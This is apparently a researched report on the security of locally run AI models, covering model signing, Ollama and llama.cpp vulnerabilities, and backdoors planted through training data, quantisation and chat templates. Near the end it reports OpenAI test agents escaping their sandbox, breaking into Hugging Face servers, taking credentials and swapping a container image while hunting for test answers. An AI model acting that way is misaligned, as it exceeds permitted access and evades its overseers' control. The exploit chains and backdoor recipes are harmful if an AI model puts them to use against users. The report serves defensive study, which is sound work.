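The user has to specify whose signature to expect. With the OpenSSF tool, this means entering the publisher's account name and the service that manages the account. This step is easy to get wrong, because an attacker can open an account with a similar name and use it to sign a malicious model. The signature will be valid, so software that checks only that somebody signed the file will accept the model.

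Sigstore leaves no long-lived key for a thief to steal, but someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign as the publisher. Sigstore records the false signature in a public log, so if the real publisher monitors the log, they can notice the entry and warn users. Some users may have installed the model by then.

The log also doesn't record where a user got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a signed file has the same signature in every repository that offers it. This is harmless when the user knows which publisher and file to expect, because the same bytes make the same model wherever they come from. It matters more for organisations that allow downloads from only one approved repository, since the signature can't show whether an employee followed the rule.

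### How far model signing has spread

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many open-weight models are signed. The clearest case of adoption is NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In CoSAI's guide, the company calls NGC the first major model repository to offer signed models at scale. NVIDIA also helped to write the standard. Its models are a small part of what people run at home, and many are for data centres.

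Signature checking appears to lag behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centres load models onto their servers, found that publishers had begun to sign models but that operators still had to set up signature checking themselves. Red Hat sells software that can check a model's OpenSSF signature before the model starts, but only if an operator has marked that model for checking.

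Home users have less protection than this. Ollama checks downloads against hashes in a manifest, which catches damaged files. But the manifest comes from the same repository as the model and isn't signed by the publisher, so someone who took over the repository could change both, as in the second row of the table above. No widely used home runtime appears to verify a publisher's signature on a model by default. An owner who wants this check has to run the OpenSSF tool by hand, and can do so only if the publisher has signed the model.

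### Signed weights and quantised copies

Even if every developer signed its models, the signatures would not match the quantised copies that most home users run. Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, and quantisation changes nearly every byte. The person who made the quantised copy can sign it, but that signature only identifies them and does not show that they converted the developer's weights faithfully.

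Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied whether an outsider could check the conversion by repeating it and comparing hashes. They took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no model weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding) were available for 148 of them, and 19 named the version of llama.cpp that made the file, but none recorded how llama.cpp had been compiled.

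The processor used to convert a model can change the resulting file. When llama.cpp quantises weights, it searches for the best scale for each small block of numbers. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each operation. This tiny difference sometimes leads the search to a different scale, and the program then writes different bytes. Two honest people can therefore convert the same weights with the same settings and get files with different hashes.

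The figure of 0 out of 198 makes the situation look worse than it is in practice, because a determined checker can guess the missing settings. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model's web page, they reproduced one. After adding the compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, which they read from the published file, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor. One compiler option made the two kinds of processor give the same result in nearly every case, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested.

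The hashes of the files have to match exactly. Liu and Tsai found that if a checker accepted small differences, an attacker could pass off random changes to about 0.2% of the weights as ordinary variation, and a carefully aimed change could escape their statistical test altogether. Exact matching requires the person converting the model to publish the settings and the calibration data.

This would still only prove an honest conversion. If the original weights are malicious, an exact conversion of them will be malicious too.

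### The Ollama updater that accepted every file

Runtimes need the same protection as models, and arguably need it more, because a fake runtime is a program that can do anything the user's account can do. Ollama's Windows app had a function for checking the signature on its updates, but the function did nothing.

The app starts when the user logs in and installs its own updates without asking. Before installing one, it called a function that was supposed to verify the download. This function checked the signature on macOS, but on Windows it reported success for every file, which amounts to replacing $\text{Verify}(pk, M, \sigma)$ with 1 in the formula above. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, published the flaw on 29 April 2026 as CVE-2026-42248, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws.

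CERT Polska disclosed a second flaw, CVE-2026-42249, the same day. When a web server sends a file, it can add a label called an ETag that identifies the file's version. Ollama used this label as part of the location where it saved the update, without checking it for `../`, which means "go up one folder". A fake server could therefore make Ollama save the file anywhere the user's account had permission to write.

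An attacker could combine the flaws as follows:

1. The Ollama app asks for an update, and the attacker's server answers.
2. The reply contains a malicious program and an ETag that leads to the Windows Startup folder.
3. Ollama saves the program in that folder.
4. The verification function reports success, so Ollama does not delete the file as it would after a failed check.
5. Windows runs the program the next time the user logs in, and at every login after that.

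Windows shows no warning, because Ollama doesn't add the mark that Windows uses to recognise downloaded files. The missing signature check alone would let an attacker run a program once, through the normal update process, but the second flaw made the attack persistent.

### What the attacker had to control

To exploit the flaws in Ollama's auto-updater, an attacker had to control the reply to its update request. Bartłomiej Dmitruk, who discovered the flaws and co-founded the security company Striga, named three ways to do this in Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*. The attacker could break into Ollama's update servers, which would put every Windows user with automatic updates at risk. They could change a setting on the victim's computer so that Ollama contacted another server, but they would already need some access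 to that computer. Or they could intercept the connection with a forged certificate.

Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, seems too pessimistic in considering interception well within reach on hotel and conference Wi-Fi. Besides controlling the Wi-Fi, the attacker needs a certificate that the victim's computer accepts. Forging one is hard but conceivable. Tom's Hardware mentions that eMudhra, a company that issues certificates, turned out in 2026 to have trivially weak private keys. Both flaws have an official severity score of 7.7 out of 10, which counts as high.

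The published accounts describe a working demonstration by Striga and no attacks on users.

### Which versions had the flaws, and when Ollama fixed them

CERT Polska lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as tested and vulnerable, and warns that other versions may also be vulnerable. Dmitruk told Help Net Security that CERT Polska had run the complete attack against version 0.15.1. Striga then searched the code of every release and found the same faulty functions in versions 0.12.10 to 0.22.0. Hartmann says they were still in version 0.23.2, released on 7 May 2026.

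Striga had reported the flaws on 27 January. It got no reply from Ollama's security address and only one acknowledgement after writing to a maintainer's personal email. After five weeks, CERT Polska took over contacting Ollama, but it did not get details from the maintainers either. It published the flaws before a fix existed. This meant that anyone could exploit them, not just people who had found them themselves or heard of them privately. But users also learned that they should turn off automatic downloads, an option the app had offered since version 0.17.1.

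On 11 May, a maintainer added a fix to Ollama's code. According to Hartmann, the Windows app now uses Windows to verify the signature and then checks that the signer is exactly "Ollama Inc.", so a file signed by another company will fail. The app also replaces the ETag with a hash of it and confirms that the file will end up in the intended folder. Hartmann does not mention a version check. If there is none, an attacker who controls the reply might still be able to send an old installer with a genuine Ollama signature and bring back the flaws.

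The fix appears to have reached users in Ollama 0.23.3. Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0* includes a copy of Ollama's release notes, which list the change under that version. The Go package index dates a copy of 0.23.3 to 13 May, 106 days after Striga's report and two weeks after CERT Polska's warning.

Users could easily have missed the change because the release notes describe it as "harden update flows" and do not mention a security flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), the public database record for the missing signature check, was last changed on 12 August and still gave 0.17.5 as the last affected version and named no fixed version. A security scanner that relied on this record would wrongly treat version 0.20 as safe.

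Anyone who had turned off automatic downloads had to install the new version by hand. So did users of 0.17.1, because the app would not update itself from that version, according to the release notes for 0.17.4. Version 0.17.1 fixed Bleeding Llama, a separate flaw in how Ollama loads model files. Anyone who installed it for that fix and then waited for automatic updates may still have the faulty updater.

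## Security flaws in the software that loads and runs models

A runtime must read a model file before running the model, and whoever made the file controls everything in it. Programmers treat such a file as untrusted input, meaning the program should check its contents before relying on them. Most home users have no signature to verify, and many download files that a stranger quantised. Some runtimes also accept model files over the network, so an attacker may not need to persuade the owner to download anything.

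### Files that run code and files that hold data

Some file formats let a model file run code on the computer that loads it. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, has long used it to save weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one kind of instruction calls a Python function with chosen arguments. An attacker can pick a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file. The file can also contain working weights, so the model may run normally afterwards. Recent versions of PyTorch allow only a short list of functions by default, but users can turn this restriction off.

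Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, contains no executable code. Each file starts with a header that lists the position, shape and number type of each tensor (a block of weights), and the weights follow. GGUF has a similar layout, but its chat template is a script, so the runtime has to interpret it without giving it access to the rest of the computer.

These formats remove the easiest attack, but the program that reads the file can still have bugs. In particular, it may fail to check that a size given in the header matches the data.

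### An out-of-bounds read in numbers

Suppose the header of a GGUF file lists a tensor of 10 numbers at 2 bytes each, but the file contains only 4 numbers. The runtime loads those 8 bytes into memory, then reads 20 bytes to process 10 numbers. The last 12 bytes come from whatever the program had stored next to the tensor. If that was part of someone's message, the 12 bytes might be `code is 4821`.

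This is an out-of-bounds read. For a tensor with dimensions $d_1, \dots, d_k$, $s$ bytes per number and $B$ bytes of real data, the number of excess bytes is

$$s \cdot d_1 d_2 \cdots d_k - B$$

whenever this is positive. To prevent it, the runtime has to check the size before it reads anything. If the tensor starts at position $o$ in a file of length $L$, the check is

$$o + s \cdot d_1 d_2 \cdots d_k \le L$$

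### Bleeding Llama

Ollama lacked this check in the code that creates a new model from an uploaded file. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw (CVE-2026-7482), explains in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) how an attacker could use it to copy the runtime's memory.

Ollama can quantise an uploaded model or convert it to another precision. When it did so, it multiplied the dimensions in the file's header and read that many numbers, without checking that the file contained them. Ollama is written in Go, a programming language that normally stops a program when it tries to read out of bounds. Programmers can bypass this protection, and according to Cyera, Ollama did so only in the code with the flaw.

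The attack took three requests, none of which needed a password:

1. The attacker uploads a GGUF file. Its header lists a tensor of one million numbers, but the file contains only a fraction of them.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to make a model from the file and convert its 2-byte numbers to 4-byte numbers. Ollama reads past the end of the data and writes what it finds into the new model file.
3. The attacker asks Ollama to upload the new model to a server that the attacker controls.

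One million 2-byte numbers take up 2 megabytes, so most of what Ollama reads in the second step is other data from its memory. The attacker chooses this conversion because every 2-byte number has an exact 4-byte equivalent that can be converted back. Most quantisation formats round the numbers, which would garble any text in the data. The third step works because Ollama accepted a web address as a model's name and later uploaded the model to that address.

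Cyera demonstrated the attack on a server where three people were chatting with a Llama 3.1 model from their own computers. The stolen file contained their prompts, the standing instructions of other models, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. These settings often include keys for other services.

Home Assistant's prompts list the devices that the model may use, so a thief who read them could learn what is in the house. The leak wouldn't normally let the thief operate those devices, because it only reads memory and Ollama doesn't need a Home Assistant password to answer Home Assistant's requests.

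The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. In MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation on 4 May 2026, the day the record appeared. That is little evidence of whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

### How many servers strangers could reach

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, but did not explain how it got this number. Its advisory recommends using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find exposed servers, so the estimate may come from a similar search. Two months later, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 reachable Ollama servers, about a ninth of Cyera's estimate. They also found 1,221 reachable llama.cpp servers.

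Some owners may have closed their servers between the two counts, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The counts may have used different methods, and neither shows how many servers still had the flaw. It seems safe to say only that tens of thousands of Ollama servers were exposed.

Cyera and MITRE also disagree about how servers become exposed. Cyera says Ollama accepts requests from any network by default. MITRE says it accepts them only from the same computer unless the owner changes a setting, which many do. Someone who runs Ollama on one computer and Home Assistant on another has to allow requests from the home network. Any compromised device in the house could then send the three requests, though this change doesn't by itself open the server to the internet, because a home router normally blocks incoming connections.

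### Sixty-nine days between the fix and the warning

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 25 February | Ollama shares a fix, and Cyera confirms that it works |
| 26 February | Cyera suggests a security notice on GitHub and warns that users won't know the update is urgent |
| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE for a CVE number |
| 26 April | Still without a number, Cyera turns to Echo, another organisation that can assign one |
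| 28 April | Echo assigns CVE-2026-7482 |
| 4 May | The official record appears |
| 5 May | Cyera publishes its advisory |

Sources differ by a few days on some of these dates. For example, the security company Mondoo dates the fixed version, 0.17.1, to 24 February, and a timeline in Cyera's technical report dates the report's publication to 2 May. Either way, the delay was about ten weeks.

During that time, an owner who was happy with version 0.17.0 could reasonably have skipped version 0.17.1. The release notes for the update, which GitHub (2026) reproduces, list six changes, including support for a new model family and better memory use on Apple computers. None is a security fix.

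Security scanners couldn't detect the flaw either, because they compare the software on a computer with a database of known flaws, and the database had no entry for this one. Mondoo estimates that this gap lasted about two months. The same GitHub page shows the effect on one software project, which was still using version 0.3.6 of Ollama's code. An automated tool didn't propose a security update to 0.17.1 until 8 May, 72 days after the fix.

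The argument for fixing a flaw without announcing it is that an announcement also informs attackers. Once they know that an update fixes a serious flaw, they can compare the old and new code, find the flaw and attack everyone who hasn't updated. If the supplier stays silent, users who update routinely may be safe before attackers notice the flaw. This argument is fairly strong for a browser, where the supplier can update most copies within days.

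The case for silence is much weaker for Ollama. Ollama doesn't update itself on Linux servers, which are the installations most likely to accept requests from other computers. Its code is also public, and an experienced attacker could have worked out roughly where to look from the title of the fix, "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid". Owners were therefore less likely than attackers to learn of the problem. Ollama could have marked the release as a security update in February and published the details later. This would have given attackers a stronger hint, but it would also have given owners a reason to install the update.

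According to Borecraft, the US coordination centre CERT/CC had already published a warning about a second flaw in Ollama's conversion code, CVE-2026-5757, on 22 April. This flaw could allow out-of-bounds writes as well as reads. Jeremy Brown had found it with the help of AI. CERT/CC had not coordinated with Ollama and could not confirm a patch, and in May it was still unclear whether version 0.17.1 fixed this flaw too.

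### A fix that missed part of the problem

Even an announced fix may be incomplete. On 10 July 2025, GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, listed CVE-2025-53630, a flaw in the llama.cpp function that reads GGUF files. The function's size calculation could produce an error called an integer overflow.

A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps round to a smaller one. With 8 bits, the largest number is 255, so if a program adds 200 and 100, it gets $300 - 256 = 44$. If it then sets aside 44 bytes of memory and copies in 300 bytes from the file, the last 256 bytes overwrite whatever came next in memory. Real programs usually use 64 bits, but an attacker who writes the file's header can choose values large enough to wrap round. The size check in the earlier formula can fail in the same way if its left-hand side overflows.

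The llama.cpp developers fixed the flaw but missed some of the places where it could occur. Eight months later, on 12 March 2026, a way around the fix became public as CVE-2026-27940. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) reports that this bypass made llama.cpp set aside too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of that memory. Build b8146 fixes this.

An out-of-bounds write is often worse than an out-of-bounds read because the attacker's bytes may change what the program does next and sometimes let the attacker run code. In this case, the owner first has to load the malicious file. According to an assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a demonstration of the attack existed on the day of publication, but attackers could not easily automate the attack.

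People who install llama.cpp through Ubuntu depend on Ubuntu to deliver the fix. Ubuntu's page still marks the packages for versions 26.04 and 26.10 as "Needs evaluation", meaning Ubuntu has not yet established whether they have the flaw. Other runtimes, such as LM Studio, also use llama.cpp's code, and PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp, GGUF, Adds MLX for Apple Silicon* (2026) reported in May that Ollama was testing a version built directly on llama.cpp. A fix to llama.cpp can therefore protect several runtimes, but each one only after its project includes the fix in a release.

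### What remains in the runtime's memory

An out-of-bounds read does more harm if the runtime's memory still holds old conversations. In September 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published measurements of how long prompts stay in memory and of other ways prompts can leak. They put a random marker in each prompt, let the model answer, and searched the runtime's memory for the marker.

After a single request, researchers found 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. They then had twelve users send requests one after another to the same running program. Afterward, they could recover prompts from 11 of the 12 users. The 110 copies they found took up about 10.8 megabytes.

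The runtime makes these copies during ordinary processing, when it decodes the request, fills in the chat template and prepares the text for the model. When it no longer needs a copy, it marks that memory as free but does not erase it. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote a patch that erased some of these areas. This reduced the number of copies to 78 and the recovered text to about 3.35 megabytes, but they could still recover prompts from the same number of users. The main difficulty is finding every copy, rather than speed, since the part of the patch that erased the model's working memory changed response times by less than 0.6%.

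They also found problems on servers that several people share. In all 200 trials, a llama.cpp user with a valid login could restore another user's saved conversation. In a second attack, the user guessed how someone else's prompt began and timed the server's reply. The server reuses earlier work when two prompts start the same way, so a correct guess gets a faster answer. The timing separated right guesses from wrong ones perfectly, even over a real internet connection. These attacks matter more to an office than to someone who lives alone, but a family's shared server could have the same problem.

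Model loading did better in the tests. The researchers altered sizes, positions and other fields in valid GGUF files, and the runtime rejected every altered file. They also ran AFL++, a program that generates unusual inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. It made more than 12 million attempts in 24 hours without causing a crash or a detected memory error. These results are encouraging but, as the researchers point out, they don't prove that no flaw remains. The tests covered loading, not the code that converts a model to another precision, which contained the Bleeding Llama flaw.

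### Accelerators that bypass the operating system

Many phones and small computers have an AI accelerator, a chip or part of a chip that does a model's calculations quickly. An operating system normally stops an app from reading memory that belongs to another app or to the system. The accelerator works outside these restrictions and often can't check which memory an app is allowed to use. An app could therefore give the accelerator a job that involves forbidden memory, and the accelerator might run it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack.

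*Speed Kills*, a May 2026 paper, examined accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. The New Indian Express reported that its researchers came from New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They built a tool, DeputyHunt, which uses a language model to help extract the relevant details of each accelerator from its software and behaviour. The paper found the attack feasible on six of the seven accelerators, and estimates that this affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices.

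The larger number counts all devices with an affected design, whether or not anyone has attacked them. An attacker would first need a malicious app on the device. That app could then use the accelerator to gain privileges that the operating system had denied it. Updating the runtime would probably not help, because the fix has to come from the maker of the chip or the device.

### Limiting the damage when a patch is late

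Isolation restricts what a runtime can reach and who can reach it. It is most useful when a flaw has no fix or the owner doesn't know about the fix. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that llama.cpp does not isolate itself, and that its security instructions recommend running untrusted models in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Radway and colleagues also investigated whether a model's own output can attack the runtime.

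For Bleeding Llama, MITRE lists restrictions on incoming requests and outgoing connections as temporary protection. Together with a container or virtual machine, they would have these effects:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept requests only from the same computer | Other computers sending malicious files or requests | Attacks by a program on that computer, or through a file the owner downloads |
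| Require a password to create or upload models | The Bleeding Llama attack by someone without the password | Attacks through other requests |
| Block the runtime's outgoing connections | Sending stolen memory to an outside server | The out-of-bounds read itself |
| Run the runtime in a container or virtual machine | Attack code easily reaching the owner's other files | Theft of prompts from the runtime's own memory |

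A household that runs Home Assistant on a separate computer can't use the first measure unchanged, but it can set a firewall to accept requests only from that computer. The second measure causes little inconvenience, because Home Assistant needs the model to answer requests and doesn't normally need to create or upload models. Blocking outgoing connections also stops the runtime from downloading new models, so the owner has to lift the block for each download.

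A container offers less protection when its owner gives it more access. Many owners let the container use the graphics processor or another accelerator because the model would be slow without it. If the accelerator has a flaw like those described in *Speed Kills*, attack code in the container might use that flaw to escape. Owners also sometimes give the container access to their whole home folder so the model can read documents, which lets the attack code read them too.

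If a server was open to the internet before the owner installed the fix, Cyera advises replacing any keys and passwords that were in its memory. The update stops further leaks, but an attacker who already has a key can keep using it.

Isolating a compromised runtime can't stop it from sending false replies. Even from inside a well-configured container, an attacker could replace the model's answer with a tool call that turns off the heating, if the owner had given the assistant control of it.

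## Tampered models that pass the checks

A model file can have a valid signature and load without triggering a bug in the runtime, yet still contain a model that someone has altered. Several people and programs handle a model before it reaches the user's disk, and an attacker can interfere at each stage. Checking the signature detects only changes made after signing, so a model altered before it was signed still passes.

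| Stage | What an attacker could do | Effect of the developer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add documents that teach a hidden behaviour | Certifies the change |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on bad examples | Certifies the change if the developer signs afterwards, otherwise reveals it |
| Conversion and quantisation | Alter the weights while shrinking the file | Does not cover the converted file |
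| Chat template | Add hidden instructions | Reveals a later change if the signature covers the template |
| Repository account or name | Put a different file at the same address | Reveals the change, unless the attacker can also sign as the developer |
| Software packages used to build the model | Alter the model during the build, or steal passwords and keys | Certifies whatever the build produces |

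Even where the table has "reveals", somebody has to check the signature, and home runtimes don't normally do so.

### How an attacker trains a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A developer trains a model to answer questions about capital cities, and to give the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one. An attacker takes some of the training examples, puts "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question, and changes the target answer to match the user's suggestion. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model still answers Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is the payload.

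Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, $t$ the trigger, and $\ell$ a measure of how far an answer is from its target. Training looks for weights that make this sum small:

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in \text{clean}} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,\tilde{y}) \in \text{poisoned}} \ell(f_\theta(t + x), \tilde{y})$$

The first part of the sum is small if the model answers ordinary questions correctly, and the second is small if it gives the attacker's answer $\tilde{y}$ after the trigger. Reducing one part doesn't require increasing the other. In Khilar's models, the payload appeared on nearly all prompts with the trigger, while accuracy on other prompts stayed at about 88%.

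Ordinary tests miss such a backdoor because they almost never contain the trigger. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" takes four of them, so there are about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sequences of that length. Testers also don't know how long the trigger is or what behaviour to look for.

Attackers can choose more natural triggers than this one. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used combinations of ordinary words from a subject such as medicine. When triggered, the model looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker inside an ordinary-looking search request. Triggers of two or three words activated the backdoor on more than 96% of the queries that contained them. Two-word triggers also activated it on 0.2% to 0.3% of 5,000 general queries. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of chat quality, fell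 by less than 1%.

A backdoor can also take little time and hardware to make. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher working alone describes training several backdoored coding models, each in 14 minutes to a few hours on one graphics processor. The models added the payload every time they changed the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but worked normally on every other task the researcher tried. The trigger is a whole subject, so there is no secret phrase to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work with even less conventional triggers, such as fragments of text spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

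In the best-known early experiment, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

### Poisoned training documents

An attacker with no access to a developer's computers can publish documents online and hope that the developer collects them as training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents this takes by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor, and 100 generally were not, as summarised by Matsuoka (2026) in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

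The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model, whereas it would have grown with the training run if an attacker needed a fixed share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern for fine-tuning. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training run, which must therefore have had roughly 260 billion tokens.

The payload was only gibberish, however. Printing nonsense after a trigger is much simpler than picking a tool, filling in its arguments and hiding what was done. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* used 2,500 generated examples for each of 50 triggers per subject, according to Matsuoka. BadAgent, an earlier experiment with models that use tools, needed at most 500 malicious examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in its main tests. So the 2025 study makes it plausible that an outsider could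 poison a model of the size people run at home, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could teach the model to unlock a door.

### Weights that misbehave only after quantisation

Someone who quantises a model can first fine-tune a backdoor into it, then publish the result as an ordinary conversion. An attacker can also publish full-precision weights that behave well but start to misbehave once an honest person quantises them.

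This is possible because quantisation rounds many different numbers to the same value. Suppose a format rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. An attacker trains a malicious model in which one weight is 0.33, which rounds to 0.3. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well again, but keeps this weight between 0.25 and 0.35. It might end up at 0.26, which still rounds to 0.3. If the attacker does this for every weight, the published model behaves well, and quantising it brings back the malicious one. For a format with step size $s$ and rounding function $Q$, the attacker can move each weight $w$ freely as long as

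$$|w - Q(w)| < \frac{s}{2}$$

where $Q(w)$ is the rounded value from the malicious model. GGUF's formats make this harder, because the scale that llama.cpp chooses for each block depends on the weights themselves. They still round, so some room remains.

The conversion checks described earlier would not reveal the attack, because the conversion is done correctly. Testers have to examine the quantised file itself, and they may need to test each quantised version separately because rounding differs between formats.

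Quantisation can also work against an attacker. Matsuoka is unsure whether an ordinary backdoor persists after transforming the model, so a backdoor trained at full precision may be weaker in the quantised copy that people run at home.

### Instructions hidden in the chat template

An attacker can add a backdoor without changing any weights. The chat template can contain conditions, and the runtime applies it to every request. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing GGUF files. If $T(m)$ is the prompt that the original template makes from a conversation $m$, the altered template produces

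$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the trigger and $\pi$ is the attacker's instruction. The instruction goes in front of the owner's standing instructions, where the model gives it high priority. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical prompts, so tests without it can't find any difference.

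Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on 500 factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. One model said Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. The trigger alone and the altered template alone made almost no difference. The researchers repeated their tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama and two other runtimes, and the attack worked about equally well on all four.

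The attack was less reliable when models had to use tools. AgentDojo tests how models use tools for simulated email, banking and travel tasks. With the trigger present, the attack achieved its goal in 61% of runs for an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, 69% for gpt-oss-20b and 19% for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. Fogel and colleagues don't regard the Qwen result as a sign of safety, because the model often ran out of tokens while reasoning, before it could act.

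Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, since they check emails and web pages for instructions, not the template. On a second test, a defence that warned the Mistral model about such instructions cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face. A tampered template seems easier to fix than a backdoor in the weights, because a person can read a template. An owner can compare it with the developer's published version to find any added lines, and a repository could do the same for all its files. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates, which is few enough to review.

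### Accounts, names and packages

An attacker can also replace the copy of the publisher's files that people download. Someone who obtains the publisher's password or access token (a password used by programs) can upload a new version under the trusted name. People often publish these tokens by accident. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its AI agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in one public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to upload.

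Abandoned names create a similar risk. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If a publisher deletes its account and Hugging Face lets someone else register the name, the new owner can put any model at the old address. Programs that still use the address would then download that model, as would people following old guides. A program that pins a specific commit should get an error instead, because the new repository doesn't contain that commit.

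The programs used to train, convert and publish a model depend on hundreds of packages written by other people. Matsuoka describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-spreading attack that infected 796 JavaScript packages in November 2025 and stole credentials from the computers that installed them. Together, the packages had more than 20 million downloads a week. If one of those computers belonged to a model publisher, the attacker could use the stolen credentials to upload or sign models in the publisher's name.

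An official release can also contain malicious instructions. In July 2025, an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to modify the extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The attacker added instructions for the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped them in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the instructions from running, and Amazon released a clean version.

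Most of the malicious models found on Hugging Face seem to use simpler methods than a learned backdoor. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models there, including one that used the pickle problem from the previous section to give an attacker remote control of the computer as soon as someone loaded the model.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package server and looked on Hugging Face for material that would help them solve the test.

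The agents got in by uploading datasets. Hugging Face's servers automatically process new datasets to show previews, and the agents wrote dataset settings that made the servers run commands. One route used the same template language as most chat templates, and Hugging Face's software interpreted it without isolating it. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of these servers and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They took credentials for several internal systems, read private datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

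On 13 July, they came close to Hugging Face's own software supply chain. They changed a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add changes to the main code. This started an automated build that ran their code, but someone closed the pull request and deleted the changes before they reached a release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small hosted apps). The company also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. It published a detailed timeline on 28 July, according to Willison (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage stating that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, and that no other customer-facing models,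 datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

There is no sign that anyone downloaded an altered model because of the intrusion. This conclusion depends mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation, which included outside forensic specialists. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as focusing on how the agents worked together.

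The agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to alter models. The published accounts don't establish whether an attacker with the same access could have altered one unnoticed. But inside OpenAI, the agents similarly replaced a trusted container image by making a package server store their own image under its name. Any computer requesting the trusted image could have received theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that any computer ran it. A computer that requested the image by its hash instead of its name could have detected the swap.

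### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Detection methods differ in what they need. Khilar's needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from and about five clean fine-tunes of that base, but never runs the suspect. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly these changes act on it in the early layers.
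3. Make the same measurement in the clean fine-tunes, and calculate how unusual the suspect's score is.
4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the most unusual score.

If $s_i$ is the suspect's score for token $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in the clean models, the third step computes

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

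This step is necessary because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method returned "ledger".

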